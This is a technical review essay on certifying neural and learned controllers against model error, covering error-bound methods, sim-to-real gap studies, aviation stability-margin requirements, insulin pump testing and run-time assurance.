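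1. Drive the plant with random inputs and fit a linear model by least squares.
2. Bound the distance between the fitted model and the true one, either from theory or with the bootstrap, which estimates the error by simulation.
3. Design a controller that stabilises every plant within that distance.

Recht's example is a toy model of a data centre with three server racks. Each rack heats up by itself, and cooling is penalised heavily. A single rack, ignoring heat exchange with its neighbours, shows the danger of leaving out the second step. Suppose its temperature deviation follows x(next) = ax + u with a = 1.01, and the cost function is x² + 1,000u². If the fit gives a = 0.95, the fitted rack cools down unaided, so the optimal policy for it is only u = −0.0089x. On the real rack, this policy multiplies the deviation by 1.0011 at each step, so the deviation grows. A robust design that allows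 for an error of 0.06 has to cover a = 1.01 and therefore cools harder. In Recht's simulations of all three racks, controllers designed from the fitted model alone frequently failed to stabilise the real system. The robust design performed only somewhat worse with a bootstrap estimate of the error than with the exact error.

Allowing for error weakens the performance guarantee, however. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) compares bounds on how far a controller's cost exceeds the optimum. If the error in the model's matrices is at most ε, the bound is proportional to ε for Dean and colleagues' robust design and to ε² for a design that treats the estimate as exact. Since ε typically shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, the two bounds shrink as 1/√N and 1/N.

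Both results require ε to be small, and the requirement is much stricter for the design that ignores the error. For the single rack, the published conditions guarantee the robust design for ε up to 0.006 and the other design for at most 0.0008. These conditions are very cautious, because the design that ignores the error stays stable until the estimate of a is about 0.053 too low. They also depend on the true plant's optimal gain and closed-loop speed, which are unknown, so an engineer can't check them from the estimate alone.

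The error bounds also assume that the model has the right form. Suppose a motor delivers tanh u when commanded u, and the engineer tests it with commands of 0.5 and −0.5. Every reading fits a motor strength of b = 0.92 perfectly, so the computed uncertainty is zero. At commands of 2 and −2, the effective strength is only 0.48, but the policy u = −2x stabilizes the plant dx/dt = x + b u only if b exceeds 0.5. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for practitioners, warns that computed bounds understate the real variability when structural errors of this kind outweigh noise. It recommends refitting the model to data from different excitations and comparing the actual scatter of the results with the computed scatter. The validation data should also cover the whole intended use.

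### Bounds that assume smoothness

When the form of the model error r(x) is unknown, one can still assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply r can change. Suppose exact measurements give r = 0 at x = 0 and r = 0.5 at x = 1. These measurements rule out every L below 0.5 but are consistent with every L of 0.5 or more.

At x = 0.5, r must lie within L/2 of each reading, so it is between 0.5 − L/2 and L/2, a range of width L − 0.5. Increasing L by one unit widens the range by one unit, or by d units if the readings are a distance d apart. Halving the spacing halves the extra width caused by a cautiously large L, but it greatly increases the number of measurements when there are many state variables.

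With this error, the loop becomes dx/dt = −x + r(x). The Lyapunov function V = x² tolerates any error smaller than |x|, so at x = 0.5 the error must stay below 0.5. The certificate holds there if L = 0.9 and fails if L = 1.1, and the data give no reason to prefer either value.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a certifier on this calculation. The certifier checks a fixed sequence of commands, such as the short bursts of actions that some learned policies produce, before a robot executes it. The user supplies L for each component of the state and input. The certifier first looks for pairs of measurements that contradict L, then bounds the error around the planned path and computes a tube that must contain the real trajectory. It issues a certificate only if the tube avoids every obstacle and stays in the region where L is supposed to hold.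 Otherwise it withholds the certificate and records the reason.

Huang and colleagues also prove that when a plan goes beyond the data, such a method needs an assumption about the error away from the measurements to produce a tube of finite width that contains the trajectory of every plant consistent with the data. A smoothness assumption makes the width finite but not arbitrarily small, because two plants can agree at all measured points, differ slightly at one unmeasured point on the path, and end up far apart if the dynamics amplify the difference. In tests on two benchmark systems, methods calibrated on earlier errors sometimes produced narrow tubes that no longer contained the real trajectory, in places where Huang and colleagues' certifier issued no certificate. The value of L has to come from another source, such as known equations whose parameters lie in known ranges.

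Gaussian processes are a common alternative. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that expresses how strongly errors at nearby states resemble each other. Regression then gives an estimate μ(x) of the error and a standard deviation s(x) that grows away from the data. To turn these into a guarantee, one needs a bound B on the norm of r, a number that measures how large and how irregular r is by the standards of the kernel. For exact measurements,

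|r(x) − μ(x)| ≤ s(x) √(B² − B₀²),

where B₀ is the smallest norm that fits the data. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the same two readings, B₀ is 0.63 and s(0.5) is 0.17. The table shows what follows at x = 0.5 from different assumptions.

| Assumption | Possible error at x = 0.5 | Is it below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.45 | yes |
| L = 1.1 | −0.05 to 0.55 | not certain |
| B = 1 | 0.14 to 0.41 | yes |
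| B = 2 | −0.06 to 0.61 | not certain |

The norm has the same weakness as the Lipschitz constant. Data show that B is at least 0.63 but give no upper limit, so engineers usually guess B. The kernel is also a guess. If errors resemble each other over only half the assumed distance, s(0.5) rises from 0.17 to 0.59. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that Gaussian-process guarantees rely on a well-calibrated model. Between the data points, the width of such an error band comes largely from choices made beforehand, even though it looks measured on a plot.

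### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction bounds the prediction error without assuming smoothness. It sorts n past prediction errors by size and takes as its threshold the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so it stays within the threshold with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets of past errors, and it may be lower for a particular set.

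The "same source" condition is hard to meet in a feedback loop, because the controller influences which states and commands occur. Suppose the model is dx/dt = x + u, but the real motor delivers only 90 per cent of u, so the model error has size 0.1|u|. An engineer calibrates with u = −2x at states spread evenly between 0 and 1, obtains a threshold of about 0.19 and, relying on it, switches to u = −10x. At the same states, 81 per cent of the errors now exceed the threshold, even though the motor has not changed.

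*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with this by adding to the threshold a number M at least as large as any increase in error the new policy can cause. In the example, M = 0.8 is enough, but calculating it requires knowing that the motor is at most 10 per cent weak, which is the kind of bound the calibration was meant to supply.

The plant can change as well. For the small quadrotor in the wind, Pan and colleagues consider the standard condition too strong, because successive errors are correlated and the wind varies. They give recent errors more weight, multiplying the weight by a factor ρ below 1 for each step into the past. Their formula implies a limit on how quickly old errors can be discounted. It assigns a weight of at least 1 − ρ to the possibility that the next error is arbitrarily large, so the bound is infinite if 1 − ρ exceeds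 α. For 95 per cent confidence, ρ must be above 0.95, so the method averages over at least about 20 samples. When a gust first arrives, all of those samples date from before the wind changed.

Trakas and colleagues drop the calibration set and test the error bound while the robot moves. Their safety filter predicts the barrier function h one step ahead and leaves a margin c for model error. The margin is large enough at a given step if the measured h falls short of the prediction by no more than c. The filter starts with a large margin known to be safe and collects evidence on whether smaller ones are enough.

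The evidence for each candidate margin starts at 1. In their example with α = 0.1, it is multiplied by 1.05 at each step where the margin is sufficient and by 0.55 at each step where it is not. If the risk of an insufficient margin were always at least 10 per cent, the evidence would not grow on average, and it would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. Once it reaches 20, the filter can certify the candidate. This takes 62 steps without a failure, and each failure cancels the gain from about 12 successful steps.

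The argument remains valid under feedback because it depends only on the risk at each step, given everything that has happened so far. It also allows the engineer to check the result after every step, which would invalidate many ordinary tests. But the certificate shows only that a margin was sufficient at some past time. Using that margin now requires assuming a limit on how much the risk has risen since. The initial safe margin is also a bound on the model error that somebody must know. Trakas and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, not on hardware.

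### From an error bound to a certificate

Using an error bound in a proof is easier than establishing the bound. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, learn a linear model of a plant, add a block that represents the model error, and certify limits on the state under a neural policy. On a cart and pole, their result was five times better than one based on the network's steepness alone. The proof applies if the block over-approximates the real error, and they leave ensuring this to other data-driven methods.

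In newer work, the proof covers every model consistent with the recorded data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does this for data with additive perturbations, and jointly trains the policy, the Lyapunov function, and the parameter that balances the resulting uncertainty. The list of possible terms in the equations must still be complete. Wooding and colleagues mention related methods that permit missing terms, but these need a known bound on the missing part.

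Measurements on real robots are rarer. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compared a simulator with the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots. From 600 observed differences it computed, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new difference has at least a 99.5 per cent chance of being below 0.198. These percentages follow from the sample size, because if more than 0.5 per cent of all differences were larger than some value, the chance of 600 independent samples all falling below it would be less than 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. For a walking quadruped the corresponding probability was 97 per cent, for which 99 samples are enough. The method then searches for controller settings that are likely to work on the simulator with a disturbance of the measured size.

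This is evidence about hardware, and it assumes that future differences come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Even if they do, 0.5 per cent of differences, or five in every thousand, would be larger than the bound, so it cannot simply replace the worst-case bound in a Lyapunov or barrier proof.

A bound that varies with the state and the command can be less conservative than a single number. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to output such a bound on the difference between simple equations and a detailed simulator. For a wheeled robot that moves at most 0.3 metres per time step in each direction, the network's bound is at most 0.11 metres at the sampled points. To cover the points in between, they add the sample spacing multiplied by the relevant steepness limits, which comes to about 0.2 metres.

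The network's permitted steepness of 10 accounts for 0.17 metres of that addition, and the estimated steepness of the difference, which depends on the robot, accounts for only about 0.02. A constant bound of 0.11 has no steepness, so it would need only the smaller addition. The result would be about 0.13 metres everywhere, which is tighter than the network's bound at every sampled point. Training a flatter network would help more than collecting denser data. The steepness of the difference is also estimated from samples, so it has the weakness already described.

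Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allow the simulator to behave randomly. They had designed an earlier controller for a TurtleBot, another small wheeled robot, on the assumption that the simulator always responds the same way. It collided 44 times in 1,000 simulated runs from one starting state. To design the new controller, they repeated each sampled combination of state and command 1,000 times and bounded the difference between the average result and the one the equations predict. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the sampling argument above, this result alone shows with 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability from that starting state is below 0.3 per cent in that simulator.

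The formal guarantee is harder to accept. Its figure of 95.95 per cent applies to the average trajectory, which can clear an obstacle that individual runs hit. With the variance bounds listed in the paper, the formula gives only about 57 per cent. The listed error bound also allows a position error of 0.112 metres per 0.01-second step, but the robot at full speed moves only 0.01 metres in that time. No controller could keep the robot away from obstacles against errors eleven times as large as its own movement, so the successful controller cannot have withstood errors as large as the bound allows. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on a real robot to future work.

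Other recent work certifies the machine's behaviour directly. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) combines simulators with trials on real robots to estimate an interval for a performance measure. In nearly all its tests, the intervals are narrower than those from competing methods. One test measures how accurately a Unitree G1 humanoid follows commanded speeds and turning rates. Such an interval helps judge how well the robot performs, but a robot can track commands well on average and still have almost no stability margin.

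*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) fits a Lyapunov function V to recorded tracking errors without any model. To allow for noise, it relaxes the Lyapunov decrease condition to dV/dt ≤ ε for a small positive ε. V can then rise forever at rate ε, so the relaxed condition does not establish stability even along the recorded trajectory. The paper gives no experimental figures.

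Like the 25 per cent torque bound, measured bounds that depend only on the present state and command cannot describe a lag, and the measurements may not reveal one. If a lagging motor has been delivering a torque of 1 and receives the command −1, the error is 2 at that instant but may be close to zero a second later. The error an engineer records for that command therefore depends on what the motor was doing before the test. An error caused by delay follows from earlier commands and is not a fresh random draw at each step, although Sangeerth and colleagues count actuator delays among the sources of randomness in a simulator. Engineers can use existing recordings to test whether the model's errors correlate with past commands. If they do, the uncertainty set needs a block with memory, whatever the size of the errors.

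## What do safety-critical sectors ask for before deployment?

Aviation is the sector with established numerical requirements for stability margins. The customary figures, 6 decibels of gain and 45 degrees of phase, appear in MIL-F-9490D, a US military specification for flight control systems dated June 1975. They are the middle row of a table in which the required margin rises with the frequency of the motion and falls with airspeed.

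| Frequency of the motion | Operational speeds | Limit speed | Disk size that guarantees the operational figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 hertz | 4.5 dB, 30 degrees | 3 dB, 20 degrees | 0.54 |
| From 0.06 hertz to the first structural vibration | 6 dB, 45 degrees | 4.5 dB, 30 degrees | 0.83 |
| Above the first structural vibration | 8 dB, 60 degrees | 6 dB, 45 degrees | 1.15 |

At 15 per cent above the limit speed, the aircraft only has to be stable at its nominal gain and phase. The gain figures apply to both increases and decreases in gain, because an airframe that is unstable on its own can be lost if it has too little or too much feedback.

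The last column is derived from the disk margin with zero skew and is not part of the specification. A gain factor g requires a disk of size 2(g − 1)/(g + 1), and a phase change φ requires one of size 2 tan(φ/2). A gain change of 6 dB therefore requires a disk of size 0.67, and a phase change of 45 degrees requires 0.83. The larger disk covers both, while the smaller one would guarantee only 37 degrees of phase.

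Meeting the specified gain and phase margins does not guarantee the disk margin. The specification requires varying the gain or the phase of one feedback path while all the others stay at their nominal values. The seventh-order loop that Seiler and colleagues constructed would satisfy the middle row even though its Nyquist curve passes close to the critical point. Their spinning satellite would also satisfy that row.

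Junnarkar and colleagues certified a margin for their neural network that matches only the weakest entry in the table, for very slow motions at the limit speed. Matching the middle row would require a disk more than twice as large.

### Where the figures come from

The drafters chose 6 decibels and 45 degrees from the range that earlier successful aircraft programmes had used, and considered them the minimum for largely trouble-free service. No theorem singles out these values. For an aircraft standing on the ground, the specification requires 6 decibels, although one study available to the drafters recommended 12.

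*Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (Hartsook and Valery, 1977) compared the specification's new text with two existing aircraft, the YF-17 fighter prototype and the C-5A transport, and concluded that applying it to the C-5A would have changed little in that aircraft's development. This supports reading the specification as a record of good practice. It also means the figures reflect the model errors of conventional aircraft with conventional controllers. A learned controller that reacts faster or more steeply may encounter larger errors.

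The margins in the table grow with frequency because models and tests become less accurate at higher frequencies. They shrink at the limit speed because the military accepts poorer behaviour outside the operational range. The drafters considered later modifications to the aircraft as well as the manufacturing tolerances and wear that Lehtomaki and colleagues quoted. Most aircraft receive a series of small modifications, each harmless by itself, which together can shift the margins considerably over several years.

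A contractor may also derive its own margins, with the buyer's approval. It estimates the gain and phase errors expected in service, chooses a probability of exceeding them that suits the importance of the function, and sets the margins accordingly. The margins must be at least half the tabulated values, so the minimum for the middle row is 3 decibels and 22.5 degrees. This method seems more sensible for a learned controller because it starts with the errors of the particular machine.

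Engineers can seldom measure the high-frequency margins in flight, because when they raise the gain, a slower motion usually becomes unstable first and hides the faster one. They therefore show compliance mostly by analysis, computing the margin from the same model whose errors it is meant to cover.

The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), numbered MIL-DTL-9490E, replaced the 1975 specification but was marked inactive for new designs from its date of issue. It refers designers to AS94900, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. MIL-DTL-9490E can still be used for existing designs, and SAI Global's *MIL-DTL-9490 Revision E Notice 1* (2019) lists it as current. The first issue of AS94900, SAE International's *Aerospace*, also contains a table of gain and phase margin requirements. SAE International published a revision, *Vehicle Management Systems* (2018),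 in August 2018. Both versions are for military aircraft with a pilot on board.

### What the FAA requires of airliners

Junnarkar and colleagues write that gain and phase margins are part of the regulations of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is only loosely true. The airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, and the relevant section, 25.629, covers instabilities in which the structure bends. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, it requires "a proper margin of stability" at all speeds up to the design dive speed but gives no figure in decibels or degrees. Researchers could also be referring to the FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022), a section on aircraft that need automatic systems to fly acceptably. It requires a clear warning to the pilot when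 such a system fails.

The FAA's advisory circular *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends that, for structural vibrations, any single feedback loop have at least 6 decibels of gain margin and, separately, at least 60 degrees of phase margin, rather than the customary 45. The circular is not legally binding, and applicants may propose other criteria with technical justification.

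Both margins apply in full up to the dive speed and may then decrease linearly to zero at a speed 15 per cent higher. If the dive speed were 400 knots, the recommended margins at 430 knots would be 3 decibels and 30 degrees. The extra 15 per cent of speed is also a margin, equivalent to about 32 per cent more aerodynamic force, because force grows roughly with the square of the speed. In the 1940s the rule required 20 per cent more speed, or 44 per cent more force.

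Designers can meet the required phase margin at a vibration's frequency without knowing the phase there if they keep the loop's gain below one half. The gain margin at that frequency is then at least 6 decibels, and no phase shift alone can bring the loop to the critical point. The military drafters recommended this for all the higher-frequency vibrations, usually by filtering the feedback signal. The method also suits a neural network if the filter sits between the network and the actuator or sensor and the network cannot undo the filter's effect.

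The circular covers autopilots, yaw dampers and "any other feedback system" that could interact with the structure, which would include a learned controller however it was trained. For slower motions, civil rules tend to regulate the aircraft's behaviour rather than the control loop. For example, eCFR's *Dynamic stability* requires short-period oscillations in one category of large helicopters to die away over a stated range of speeds, both with the controls free and with them held fixed. An aircraft can meet this requirement with hardly any margin.

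### Checking the model on the ground and in flight

A required margin is of little use unless someone checks the model, and most of the FAA circular is about such checks. Applicants compare the structural model with the results of a ground vibration test, in which exciters shake a complete aircraft and sensors record the frequency, shape and damping of each significant vibration. They also adjust the modeled aerodynamics of the control surfaces to match experiments, then vary the uncertain quantities. If the margins are sensitive to any of these quantities, further tests may be necessary.

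Engineers then run flight tests at increasing speeds. The crew excites the vibrations the analysis found most likely to combine, and engineers check whether the damping falls as the aircraft approaches its maximum test speed. If they cannot identify a clear trend, they add test points. This process directs the measurements to the frequencies where an error would do most harm, but it does not prove that the aircraft lies inside an uncertainty set.

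Such tests have found errors. On the XV-15, an experimental aircraft with tilting rotors, one vibration of the wing had less damping than predicted when the stability augmentation was on, and much more when it was off. Engineers traced the difference to roll-rate feedback and added a filter that removed the vibration's frequency from the signal. On the B-52 bomber, a new autopilot mode shook the control column at 4.2 hertz during its first ground test on the aircraft, and the oscillation grew until the system disconnected itself. Changing a filter and moving a force sensor fixed the problem. In both cases, the controller reinforced a motion it was not designed to control. Training in a rigid-body simulator would never reveal this kind of model error.

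For failures, the standard is different: the circular covers combinations of failures unless they are extremely improbable, meaning they occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Statistical bounds on model error that hold with a probability of 95 or 99.5 per cent fall far short of this standard, so a designer would need some other protection for cases where the bounds do not hold.

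Flights of controllers that learn or adapt are rarer. Decades after the X-15, NASA flew a neural network that adapted in flight on a modified F-15, with one tail surface frozen to imitate a failure. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots also encountered a tendency to oscillate in roll. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let trained agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could switch the agents off. These flights show that learned controllers can fly real aircraft, but they do not measure how much gain error or delay the loops would have tolerated.

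### Rules written for new kinds of controller

The FAA can write special conditions for design features that its existing rules do not cover, as it did in *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 747-8. That aircraft had a structural oscillation that neither died out nor grew without limit, and Boeing proposed to reduce it by moving the outer ailerons automatically. The FAA still counted the oscillation as an instability, and its rules did not cover a system that controls such a motion without fully suppressing it. A learned flight controller could be certified the same way, with requirements negotiated for one aircraft.

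European authorities have relied more on process. *Proposed Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2020), a consultation draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis. Its clause on validating electronic flight control laws specifies no gain or phase margin. Instead, the applicant identifies the purpose of each function, looks for conflicts with other functions that move the same actuator, analyses failures, and defines tests on a rig, in a simulator or in flight.

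The draft lists things that a linear margin would miss, including discontinuities, transitions between modes and wrong sensor data. Under the draft, decisions about whether a change has been adequately validated "should be based on engineering judgment". That leaves room for an unusual controller, but it gives the applicant and the inspector no common number to judge the validation against.

Guidance specific to machine learning adds requirements on the network itself. Under EASA's concept paper, whose second issue dates from 2024, applicants must define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component will work. They must then verify the component's stability and robustness over that domain. Stability here means that small fluctuations in the input do not greatly change the output, which differs from closed-loop stability.

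The example plant dx/dt = x + u shows the difference. The policy u = −0.9x reacts less to a sensor error than u = −2x, so it does better on the first criterion. But with u = −0.9x the loop obeys dx/dt = 0.1x and diverges. Training data covering the whole domain would not reveal this either, because the instability comes from the interaction between the policy and the plant.

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, also from 2024, separates systems that finish learning before deployment from those that keep learning in service, and it sets out principles rather than numerical limits. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the process of developing and verifying a learned component. None of these three efforts centres on a closed-loop margin. For a learned controller that drives an aeroplane's control surfaces, the margin has to come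 from the ordinary flight-control requirements, so the applicant must satisfy those as well as the AI-specific guidance.

### Insulin pumps: trials in place of margins

Automated insulin delivery is a closed loop with large model errors. A controller reads a glucose sensor and sets a pump's dose. The body's sensitivity to insulin acts like the gain b of the example plant and varies between people and from day to day. Insulin injected under the skin also acts with a delay. A controller that reacts too strongly to a delayed signal can cause dangerously low glucose.

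US device rules for controllers that dose insulin rely on clinical data and risk controls, and don't require a gain or phase margin. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials. It contained 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

Testing on virtual patients amounts to sampling an uncertainty set. If a controller keeps all 100 virtual adults safe, then with 95 per cent confidence it would fail on fewer than 3 per cent of adults drawn from the same distribution. The clinical trial has to test how well that distribution matches real patients. Unlike a stability margin, virtual testing covers realistic combinations of sensitivity and delay over whole days with meals, but a pass doesn't show how close the controller is to failing. A manufacturer could measure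 this with little extra work by scaling each virtual patient's sensitivity and lengthening the delay until the controller fails.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance avoids the need to certify the learned controller. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simpler, verified backup controller before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This approach is also known as the Simplex architecture, and ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers its use in aircraft.

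The rule for switching depends on a model. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u with a motor limited to 1 in size, which no policy can bring back once x is above 1. The backup is u = −2x, cut off at the motor's limit, and it recovers from any x below 1. The monitor knows nothing about the learned policy, so it has to assume the worst, namely that the policy pushes outwards with full force until the backup takes effect. If that takes T seconds, a state that starts at c reaches

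(c + 1)e^T − 1.

This must be below 1, so the monitor has to switch before x exceeds 2e^(−T) − 1.

| Time until the backup takes effect | Monitor must switch at |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.81 |
| 0.2 s | 0.64 |
| 0.3 s | 0.48 |
| 0.6 s | 0.10 |
| 0.69 s or more | no safe threshold |

T has to include the interval between measurements, the computation time and the motor's response time. If the designer assumes 0.1 seconds and the real figure is 0.2, the state can reach 1.21 before the backup acts, and the backup can't recover the plant from there. If T is 0.2 but the motor has only 80 per cent of its modelled strength, the backup recovers only from states below 0.8, and a monitor that switches at 0.64 may let x reach 0.96. Lowering the threshold to 0.51 would allow for the weaker motor but would confine the learned policy to about half the range.

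These calculations use the same dynamics assumptions as a certificate, but run-time assurance has two advantages. The proof concerns a simple backup controller, for which engineers can calculate ordinary stability margins, and it holds for any learned policy, including a retrained one. However, the backup must be able to recover the machine from whatever state the policy has put it in. A cautious controller that works well from level flight may not recover from a steep bank.

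A human can serve as the backup only if the machine allows enough time to take over. For large airliners in cruise, engineers commonly assume that a pilot needs three to five seconds to react to a failure and regain control. In the X-29, which has an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, a small uncorrected deviation would double about 26 times in three seconds. In the one-state model above, a pole that fast leaves at most 0.12 seconds for the handover, so the backup would have to be automatic.

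Monitors that correct commands instead of replacing the controller change the loop whenever they act, as in the aircraft example of Mousavi and colleagues. Engineers should therefore calculate stability margins in every mode and check that repeated switching between two stable modes does not sustain an oscillation.

### Are these margins too crude for a neural network?

The 1975 figures are arguably the wrong test, because they apply only to the loop linearised at the target. With the single-neuron policy u = −3 tanh x, the linearised loop satisfies every row of the military table and the FAA's recommendation, but the actual loop diverges from a starting value of 3, even though the model is exact.

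The military specification partly addresses this, but papers that quote only the two numbers omit that part. It requires the analysis to include major nonlinearities, and its drafters suggested measuring the frequency response at several amplitudes. For a sine wave of amplitude 2, the component of the policy's output at the input frequency is only 1.68 times as large as the input, down from almost 3 for small waves. The plant needs a gain above 1, so the remaining gain margin is 4.5 decibels and the policy fails the requirement in the middle row. At an amplitude of 3, the margin is 1.6 decibels. This method is approximate because it ignores the other frequencies in the distorted wave, and it proves nothing about stability, but it works well as a warning and needs only a simulator.

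The other complaint is that margin requirements keep useful controllers off the market. An authority that enforced them strictly would have grounded the X-29, and the networks trained by Junnarkar and colleagues earned somewhat less reward when they had to hold even a modest margin.

They reply that a learned controller should be compared with the controller a regulator would otherwise approve. Their network outperformed a linear controller with the same guarantee, so a margin requirement need not exclude learning. That result comes from one simulated machine, at less than half the disk size that a 45-degree margin would require, and the advantage might shrink at the larger size. Requirements can also be relaxed, as the X-29's exemption shows, and the FAA's circular allows alternatives. An applicant whose network falls short can still argue for approval, but has to provide evidence about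 the actual model errors.

Despite these objections, the requirement is worth keeping if the alternative to a crude test is no test. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could not have distinguished the two quadcopter networks of Izzo and colleagues, even though one had a delay margin three times the other's. A computer that takes 30 milliseconds to respond would have destabilised the network with the smaller margin.
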